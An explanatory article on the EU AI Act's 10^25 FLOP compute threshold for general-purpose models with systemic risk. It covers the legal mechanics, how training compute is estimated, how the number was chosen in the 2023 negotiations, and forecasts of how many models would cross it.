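# The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models, and the predictions that it would go out of date

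## What does the 10^25 threshold do, and how is training compute measured?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or education, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Chapter V has a stricter tier for models "with systemic risk", and the main test for that tier is the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer).

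Critics expected the threshold to go out of date in two opposite ways. Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold could end up covering many fairly ordinary models. They also keep finding more efficient ways to train, so a powerful model could fall below it. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but accept that there are reasons to lower the number over time and reasons to raise it, and that the right direction is not obvious.

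### The two tiers

Article 53 of the Act sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The provider must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties.

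For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds to this:

- evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it sits on.

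The open-source exemptions also no longer apply to models in the upper tier. A company that releases such a model's weights for free must provide the full documentation and meet all the obligations listed above.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules, the Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

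### How a model gets into the upper tier

Article 51 sets two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one of them.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This provision sets no numerical threshold. It calls for capabilities to be judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", which the Commission is left to specify.

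Article 51(2) provides a shortcut to the first condition. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, without any testing, when the cumulative amount of computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The count covers more than the main training run. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, it includes all the computation used in activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The same recital calls the number an "initial threshold", and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when the state of the art makes that necessary.

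Article 51(1)(b) sets the other condition, which has no minimum amount of computation. The Commission can designate a model if it finds that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account, starting with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the data set, the training compute or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.

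Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it belongs in the systemic-risk tier, but a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can still be excluded, and one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can be included.

In practice, the threshold matters more than the legal text suggests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers but set out how the Commission will enforce the law, explain that only compute-based tests oblige a provider to notify the Commission until it adopts other benchmarks. A model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP that rivals the best in the world would have high-impact capabilities under the wording of Article 51, and so would fall in the systemic-risk tier. But on the Commission's reading, its provider would have no duty to notify, and the Commission would have to identify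 the model on its own.

A second difficulty is that "the most advanced models" is a relative standard. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time, but the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until someone amends it. Without updates, the threshold will become a less accurate proxy for the standard, and a good part of the argument over it is about this problem.

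### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or, if earlier, of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters more because companies plan large training runs in detail and reserve the hardware in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins, and to notify it at that point if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, since later training can push the model over.

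Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest that developers would typically be certain that a model will cross the threshold by one to three weeks before its final pre-training run starts. They inferred this from limited public information because companies keep their planning private. They also point out that the regulator would learn little about risk from a notice at this stage, since there is no model yet to examine.

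When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission would expect benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and advises adding details of the architecture, the data and the training techniques. It will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

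A provider can't rebut the classification by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe. In the Commission's view, the risks are still there and the safeguards are part of what the upper tier requires. The duties apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and they end only when it tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. If the facts change substantially after that, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

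If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that the provider didn't report, it can designate the model itself and fine the provider, whose duties apply from the moment the model first met the condition. A provider whose model was designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. The Commission must also publish a current list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

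### Measuring training compute

The legal definition of a floating-point operation, which Law Insider reproduces, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers usually use floating-point numbers to store approximate values of real numbers. Adding or multiplying two of them counts as one operation.

FLOP here means a total number of operations. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year.

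There are two common ways to estimate the total for a given model. The first works from the model's design:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into. If the model trains on the same text several times, the tokens count each time.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, N covers only the active ones. The formula is still standard, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to compare a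 dozen or so open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, makes a good worked example because Meta published the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, describes a dense architecture, meaning that every parameter is active for every token. Technical notes on the model under the title *Llama 3.1* give 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

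6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model of this size crosses 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text would use 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The formula omits some computation, chiefly that of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues calculated its effect for Llama 3.1 405B, which did most of its training on passages of about 8,000 tokens and about 5% on passages of 131,000. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the simple formula. That difference is small for a threshold that people discuss in powers of ten, but it could decide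 whether a model very close to the threshold exceeds it.

The second way starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

Meta reported that training Llama's 405B model took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at around 40% utilisation. Nvidia lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that Meta used. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 16% above the 6ND figure. Most of the uncertainty is in the utilisation. The estimate would be 2.2 × 10^25 at 20% and 6.6 × 10^25 at 60%, so even a bad guess at utilisation would correctly place this model above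 the 10^25 threshold.

Across 23 models for which the research group Epoch AI had both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, captures everything the developer did with the chips, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design. But it can't separate one use of the chips from another, which is a problem when the rules count only some computation, as the Commission's guidelines do. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both figures, so that a large gap between them prompts questions.

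### Why lawmakers count operations at all

Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what might go wrong as a result, and they use training compute as a proxy for both.

Some evidence supports using training compute as a proxy for risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a language model and how well it predicts the next token. In an Epoch AI comparison of 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs clearly gave better predictions. Better prediction tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if they are misused or fail in widespread use. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates only imperfectly with prediction, as does prediction with capability and capability with risk, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

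Training compute is a crude measure partly because it barely reflects improvements made after the main training run. Fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, but in 2024 these techniques usually used only about 1% as much compute as the main run. The Act counts this later compute, although Heim and Koessler would have excluded it because they considered it impractical to track and without a basis in the scaling laws.

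Why put up with such a crude measure? Mostly because of timing. A regulator who wants to know about a model before its release, or before its training, has very little else to go on. Capability tests need a finished model, or at least a half-finished one, and user numbers don't exist until there are users. Compute can be worked out from the training plan. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker, whereas cutting the compute, with methods held constant, does make the model weaker. (Methods don't stay constant for long, which is the critics' point.)

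In principle, outsiders can check the figure too. The owner of a data centre knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even without seeing the model. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the Act gives anyone the legal authority to demand such data from cloud companies, and they expect thorough verification to remain limited without new legal frameworks or international agreements. For now, the system depends largely on what providers declare.

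The 10^25 threshold resembles one in the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 44 million users is hardly safer, but the cutoff is easy to check and covers roughly the right companies. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work the same way, as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, with safeguards chosen according to the results. They judge that the Act mostly fits this description. That seems fair, since crossing 10^25 mostly triggers duties to evaluate and assess the model, although the reporting and cybersecurity duties apply whatever the evaluation shows.

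The remaining reason is that training compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms and applies to companies that can afford compliance staff. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic $1.80 an hour for an H100 and leaving out salaries and experiments. A well-funded start-up could already afford $7 million. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a 10^25 run would cost around $3.5 million by late 2026.

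## Why was the number set at 10^25, and which models was it meant to catch?

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models and no compute threshold. Negotiators added the threshold in the final stage, the trilogues, which are closed talks where the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council (where the national governments sit) agree the final text of an EU law. The draft still set it at 10^26 on 28 November 2023, but the figure was 10^25 by 6 December, two days before the negotiators reached their deal.

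### One tier or two

In June 2023 the Parliament asked for obligations on all foundation models, the term then used for large general-purpose models. In October Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and led the talks for the governments, proposed tiered obligations instead. A statement from Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, describes three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by computing power, would have more. A third set of rules would cover widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users.

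Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that a tiered deal looked close after a trilogue on 24 October, and that the Parliament dropped its demand for uniform rules. They point out that the strict tier would mainly have covered the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Some supporters saw this as an advantage. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would let competitors to the big AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, similarly argues that large developers can better afford compliance and that a small firm with few customers can do less damage.

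In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The news service Agence Europe reported that they wanted a code of conduct, initially without sanctions, because they believed the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that regulation would put them at a disadvantage. On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that kept a stricter tier for models with systemic risk, which would initially be measured by computing power. The three governments presumably found it easier to accept a tier that only the largest American developers would enter than rules that covered Mistral.

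The institutions also disagreed about who should define the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to do it in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. At a meeting on 27 November, members of the Parliament suggested criteria that could change with the technology, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final compromise put a number in the law and gave the Commission the power to change it.

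### The alternatives to counting compute

Google lobbied against any threshold based on compute, users or data. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) argued that compute tracks capability only while the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and that all of these keep changing. Google pointed to small models such as Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size, and to models that learn from the behaviour of larger ones. It warned that even a regularly updated threshold could miss models that present a risk.

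In its paper, Google also criticized the number of users as a criterion, because it is unknown before release, it fluctuates, and a model with few users could still have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

Google had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to release Gemini and would have preferred rules only for high-risk uses. But it raised the same point about efficiency that later critics made, so the problem was already under discussion before the negotiators settled on a number. Google also conceded that suitable benchmarks were not yet established and that any capability indicators written into the law would quickly become outdated, which left the negotiators without a ready replacement for a compute threshold.

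A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, proposed basing the upper tier on demonstrated impact on society instead. The AI Office would set the threshold and could change it rapidly. The centre's seven possible measures included the numbers of paying customers, applications built on the model, and queries. The centre said that only the number of paying customers was something every provider should know directly, and it allowed for other kinds of measure if there was no satisfactory way to measure impact by 2025 or 2026. The Act uses compute by default, which Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) lists among the differences from the centre's proposal.

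### From 10^26 to 10^25

Two drafts show the change. Spain sent the first to the other governments on 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The second, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), is a leaked text of 6 December.

| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
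| Training compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| What counts | "Amount of compute" used for training | "Cumulative amount of compute" used for training |
| Separate presumption based on reach | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | None |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The first figure matches the one in a US executive order of 30 October. The drafters probably borrowed it, since Spain's note came only four weeks later, but the note doesn't say so.

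Neither draft explains the tenfold cut or identifies who asked for it. Dropping the user test may be part of the reason. Under the November draft, a model could enter the upper tier through its compute or its number of users. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well below 10^26 FLOP on outside estimates, but it would probably have qualified on business users, given OpenAI's customer base. Without the user test, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the upper tier empty unless the Commission designated models individually or found high-impact capabilities by other means. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 brought GPT-4 back into the upper tier.

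The figure of 10,000 business users remained as one of the factors that the Commission may consider when it designates a model, according to Kutterer (2024) in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal based on a leaked text.

The last row of the table shows a concession to the Parliament. Spain had wanted implementing acts because they give national governments more say over each decision, but it told the other governments that it might have to give way on some of them. A delegated act lets the Commission amend specified parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

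### The American threshold

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about their plans for such models, their security measures and the results of their adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators have since used the 10^26 figure.

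The law firm Morrison Foerster already pointed out in its note on the December deal, *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*, that the EU's threshold would be the lower of the two, although the firm knew the figure only from drafts.

The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, was ten times the European one. Heim and Koessler place the American threshold above the training compute of the largest models of the time, and the European threshold at that level. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model over 10^26. The US government would therefore receive reports on the next generation of models, while the EU rules would also cover some already in use.

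The factor of ten also changed which companies could expect to be covered. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated that the computation would cost $10.4 million for a 10^25 run and $104 million for a 10^26 run. His figures are higher than Heim and Koessler's $7 million and $70 million because he added 50% for failed runs and other problems. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many companies, probably including Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted in 2024 that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

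Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. But the US attached reporting duties to 10^26, while the EU attached a much longer list of obligations to the lower threshold of 10^25. Providers' right to rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk reduces this mismatch only a little.

Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, 20 months after the December 2023 deal. On that trend, 10^25 would by then be as far below the largest models as 10^24 was at the time of the deal, and the 10^26 in the November draft would be roughly as close to them as 10^25 had been. Anyone could have calculated this in 2023, but the 6 December draft has one fixed number and makes no allowance for the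 delay.

### GPT-4 and probably Gemini

The clearest evidence of which models officials meant to cover is *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers that the European Commission published within days of the deal. The Commission said there that 10^25 was an appropriate threshold because it captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". Google had launched the first Gemini models only that month, which may be why the Commission wrote "likely".

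OpenAI and Google had not published the training compute of these models. The usual outside estimates are 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for a Gemini model that it labels 1.5. It also gives 3.9 × 10^24 for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon-180B, one of the largest open models of 2023.

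On these estimates, GPT-4's training compute was only about twice the threshold, and Claude 2's was about two-fifths of it. The midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale is 9 × 10^24. The round number 10^25 separated GPT-4 from the models just behind it, whether or not anyone planned it that way. It left little room for growth, since the developer of a model like Claude 2 needed less than a threefold increase in compute to cross the threshold.

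Officials were more guarded at a Commission press conference after the deal. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, citing another outlet, reports that they said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models but had not written the rules with particular companies in mind. They left it to companies to work out whether their models were covered. The written answer is better evidence of what the Commission expected, because it names two models and the Techzine report is second-hand.

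The group grew quickly. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler had described Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection AI, as officially reported to be over the threshold, and its successor, Inflection-2.5, as probably over it. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

### A number that officials expected to change

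The Commission gave two reasons for the threshold in its questions and answers: models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful, and nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP well enough to rule out systemic risks. It called FLOP "a first proxy for model capabilities" and wrote that the threshold applied "for now", without claiming that models become dangerous at exactly that point.

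It also wrote that the AI Office could move the number "upwards or downwards", for example if there was progress in measuring capabilities objectively or a change in the computing power needed for a given level of performance. The second example is the efficiency problem that Google had raised. Both drafts also gave algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update the threshold. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) added that the Commission might introduce further thresholds alongside the first.

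Critics who show that 10^25 no longer separates the leading models from the rest confirm what the drafters expected. A stronger criticism would be that the Commission failed to update the number when it needed to, or that no compute threshold could separate those models, however often the Commission changed it.

The original reasons for the threshold could support updating it in either direction. If the purpose was to cover the two or three most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If the purpose was to cover any model as capable as GPT-4 until regulators understood the risks, it should fall as efficiency improves, and rise only once regulators are confident that such models are safe enough. In December 2023, 10^25 served both purposes, so the negotiators did not have to choose between them.

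## How many models were forecast to cross the threshold?

On 28 March 2024, two weeks after the European Parliament approved the Act, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated". He based this on the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run and gave no number or date. In 2025, three groups of researchers forecast how many models would cross the threshold in the next few years, and their estimates ranged from a few dozen to a couple of thousand.

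### Clark's cost estimate

Clark started with Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. These are a coarse format that lets the chip work twice as fast as it does with the more usual 16-bit numbers. He assumed that a developer achieves 40% of that speed, which comes to 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that assumes a bulk discount:

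10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million chip-hours

3.47 million × $2 ≈ $6.9 million

His 50% margin for things going wrong brought this to $10.4 million.

The choice of 8-bit numbers lowers this figure more than anything else. Clark pointed out that some labs, such as Inflection, had trained that way, but Erben and colleagues still described 16-bit training as the industry standard in 2025, judging by what companies publish. With 16-bit numbers and everything else unchanged, the cost doubles to about $14 million, or $21 million with the margin. Clark also calculated the cost on the A100, Nvidia's previous chip, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode. He got $119 million for a 10^26 run, which implies about $12 million for 10^25 before any margin, even though he assumed a generous 60% utilisation and only 80 cents an hour.

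Meta's figures for the actual training run of Llama 3.1 405B imply about 8.1 million H100 hours per 10^25 FLOP. At Clark's price, that would cost $16 million, more than twice his basic figure and about one and a half times the figure with the margin. These sums exclude salaries and the experiments before a big run. In March 2025, the European Commission put the cost of reaching the threshold at "tens of millions of Euros", citing a study of training costs by Epoch AI.

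So Clark's estimate was low, probably by a factor of about two. This weakens his argument a little, since fewer companies can spend $20 million on one run than $10 million, but only temporarily, because computation is getting cheaper. At the rate prices have been falling, a run that actually cost $16 million in early 2024 would cost about $7 million by late 2026.

A bigger problem in scoring the prediction is that "companies/AI systems" could refer to companies or to models, and ten companies could easily release fifty models between them. Clark also didn't say how many the EU had anticipated, so the baseline has to come from elsewhere. In December 2023 the Commission named only GPT-4 and probably Gemini, and in March 2025 it still wrote that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models. The independent experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary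 guide to complying with the Act, wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Their statement is reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Clark was right about companies if the number of providers ends up well above 15. A much smaller count would be enough to make him right about models, because officials had only two in mind when they chose the threshold.

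### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April 2025. Its forecast gives a number of models, a date and a margin of error, so it can be checked against the actual count.

They first projected how much computation the world would use to train AI models in each year to 2028, rather than extending the past count of large models in a straight line. They then divided each year's total among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023. Next they filled each size band with individual models until its share of the computation ran out, and counted the models above each threshold. They repeated this many times with different assumptions to get a range.

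The middle step has a large effect on the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in some year, and that a fifth of it goes to models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If a typical model in that band takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that fifth produces about 67 models. Another fifth used on models ten times larger produces only about 7. A fixed threshold that starts near the top of the distribution therefore catches few models at first, then many more once the largest training runs have grown and the size bands containing the most models lie above it. Kumar and Manning found this pattern, with each year adding more models above the threshold than the last.

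They forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The range is a 90% interval, so they thought there was about a one in ten chance that the true number would fall outside it. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US export rules of the time, the range was 45 to 148.

The projection of total compute is probably the weakest part of Kumar and Manning's forecast. They took a growth rate of 3.4 times a year from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development that a group of forecasters published that same month. But that rate is for the leading AI company. In the same forecast, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year, and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5 times a year. Over four years, the higher rate gives a 134-fold increase and the lower one 26-fold. The higher rate is partly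 justified, because a few large companies do most of the training above 10^25 FLOP and their share was expected to rise. But it doesn't describe the smaller developers, who matter most for whether a fixed threshold covers too many models.

Kumar and Manning also checked their figure for 2024 against Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. This is a useful test of the starting level, but not of the growth rate.

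This forecast can't be settled until the end of 2028, but its pace can be checked sooner. About 30 models were above the threshold in April 2025. To reach the median forecast of 165, developers would have to add about 37 a year on average. Adding the same number each year would bring the total to just over 90 by the end of 2026, while growing by the same percentage each year would bring it to about 65. Since Kumar and Manning expected the additions to accelerate, a count between those two figures would be on track.

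### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI, whose data Kumar and Manning used, published its own projection in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025). The projection starts from each year's largest training run and works down to the smaller ones.

Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest run: how much the developer spends on the computing cluster, how much computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. At the start of 2025 the largest clusters cost about $3 billion. An H100 cost roughly $24,000 to $48,000 once servers and networking are included, so $3 billion would buy some 83,000 chips at a price in the middle of that range. Epoch AI assumed that each chip would deliver about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second (Clark had assumed 8 × 10^14) over a run of 100 days:

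83,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is already 36 times the EU threshold. Spending had been growing about threefold a year, price-performance about 1.3-fold and duration about 13%. Combined, these rates nearly match the historical growth in the largest runs of 4.6 times a year.

The other three inputs determine how many models fall below the largest: the number of notable models developers release each year, how many of those use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and the general shape of the distribution of compute across models, which Epoch AI took from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI then drew each year's models at random from that distribution and counted those above each threshold.

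Epoch AI made its forecast under three scenarios. The median scenario assumes that past trends continue to 2030. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters they are already building but then stop increasing their spending, and only one or two developers keep up with the largest training runs. In the aggressive one, investors invest heavily in AI because they expect it to automate much of the economy.

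| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, a total of about 10 models are above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, rising to 80 by 2028. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

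The scenarios involve a fair amount of judgement. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment and the number of models near the largest training run, then chose trajectories that roughly matched their average answers. It also estimated how much electricity all the training would need in 2030 and found the totals for the median and aggressive scenarios too high. It therefore cut its original figures for the cost of the largest cluster, which were about $300 billion (median) and $2 trillion (aggressive), by a third and a half respectively. The aggressive scenario still needed about 700 gigawatts, roughly the highest published estimate of power demand for all AI uses. Epoch AI called that plausible but unlikely. The conservative scenario is somewhat artificial because it combines low spending with a high concentration of compute, and the two needn't go together.

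These counts are for 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The published text focuses on that level and higher ones, and covers 10^25 in an interactive chart. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, so the count above 10^25 should roughly match the count above 10^26 a year and a half later. The median of 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 therefore implies about 30 above 10^25 in mid-2025, close to the number already known that spring. The 80 models at the start of 2028 imply about 80 above 10^25 in mid-2026, or nearer 60 after allowing for the smaller number of models released in earlier years. This pace is slightly faster than Kumar and Manning's median, but well within their range.

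Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 with data only up to 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Those are decent results for a field that changed so much, but the test was easier than the real forecast. In the test, Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from investment and the other inputs, so the results are little evidence of whether the spending assumptions are sound. An error of 5 is also quite large for a threshold that only ten models a year cross.

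The inputs that most affect the forecast depend on how far the threshold lies below the largest runs. For 10^26 FLOP, the number of models near the largest run matters a lot at first but hardly at all by 2030, when most models above the threshold are much smaller than the leaders. The total number of models and the shape of the distribution matter increasingly over time. Using the distribution from one unusual year instead of another could change the predicted counts by a factor of two. This shift came sooner for the EU threshold, because the largest runs already used more than ten times that much compute in early 2025.

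Epoch AI's projection for 10^25 is probably too low in the later years, because its data cover only notable models, which are those that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Nearly every model close to the largest run meets one of those tests, but a model a hundred times smaller often doesn't. At the 10^23 level, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above the line. Of these, 156 counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warned that two or three orders of magnitude below the largest runs, the true number could be four or more times its projection. On the 4.6-fold trend, the EU threshold would be in that range before the end of 2025, when the largest run would be a hundred times above it.

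### From 25 to 2,007 models

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues chart estimates of the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across all three dates, the estimates range from 25 to 2,007 models. In the text, they use "aggressive projections" of hundreds of models by 2026 to argue that the regulator could run short of staff to assess them all.

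The range of 25 to 2,007 is wide partly because it runs from the lowest to the highest point of two "functions", presumably curves fitted to Epoch AI's data, across all three dates. The study doesn't describe either function or give a separate range for each date. The 25 is presumably a low estimate for August 2025, and the 2,007 a high estimate for a year later.

The rest probably comes from extending a very short series. GPT-4, usually regarded as the first model above 10^25, came out in March 2023, and as late as July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only four, with perhaps a handful more. So few models aren't enough to estimate the growth rate reliably, and small differences in the rate soon produce large differences in the count. Starting from 30 models in April 2025, the count would reach about 75 by August 2026 if it doubled every year, and about 190 if it doubled every six months.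 It would have to double every 2.6 months to reach 2,007.

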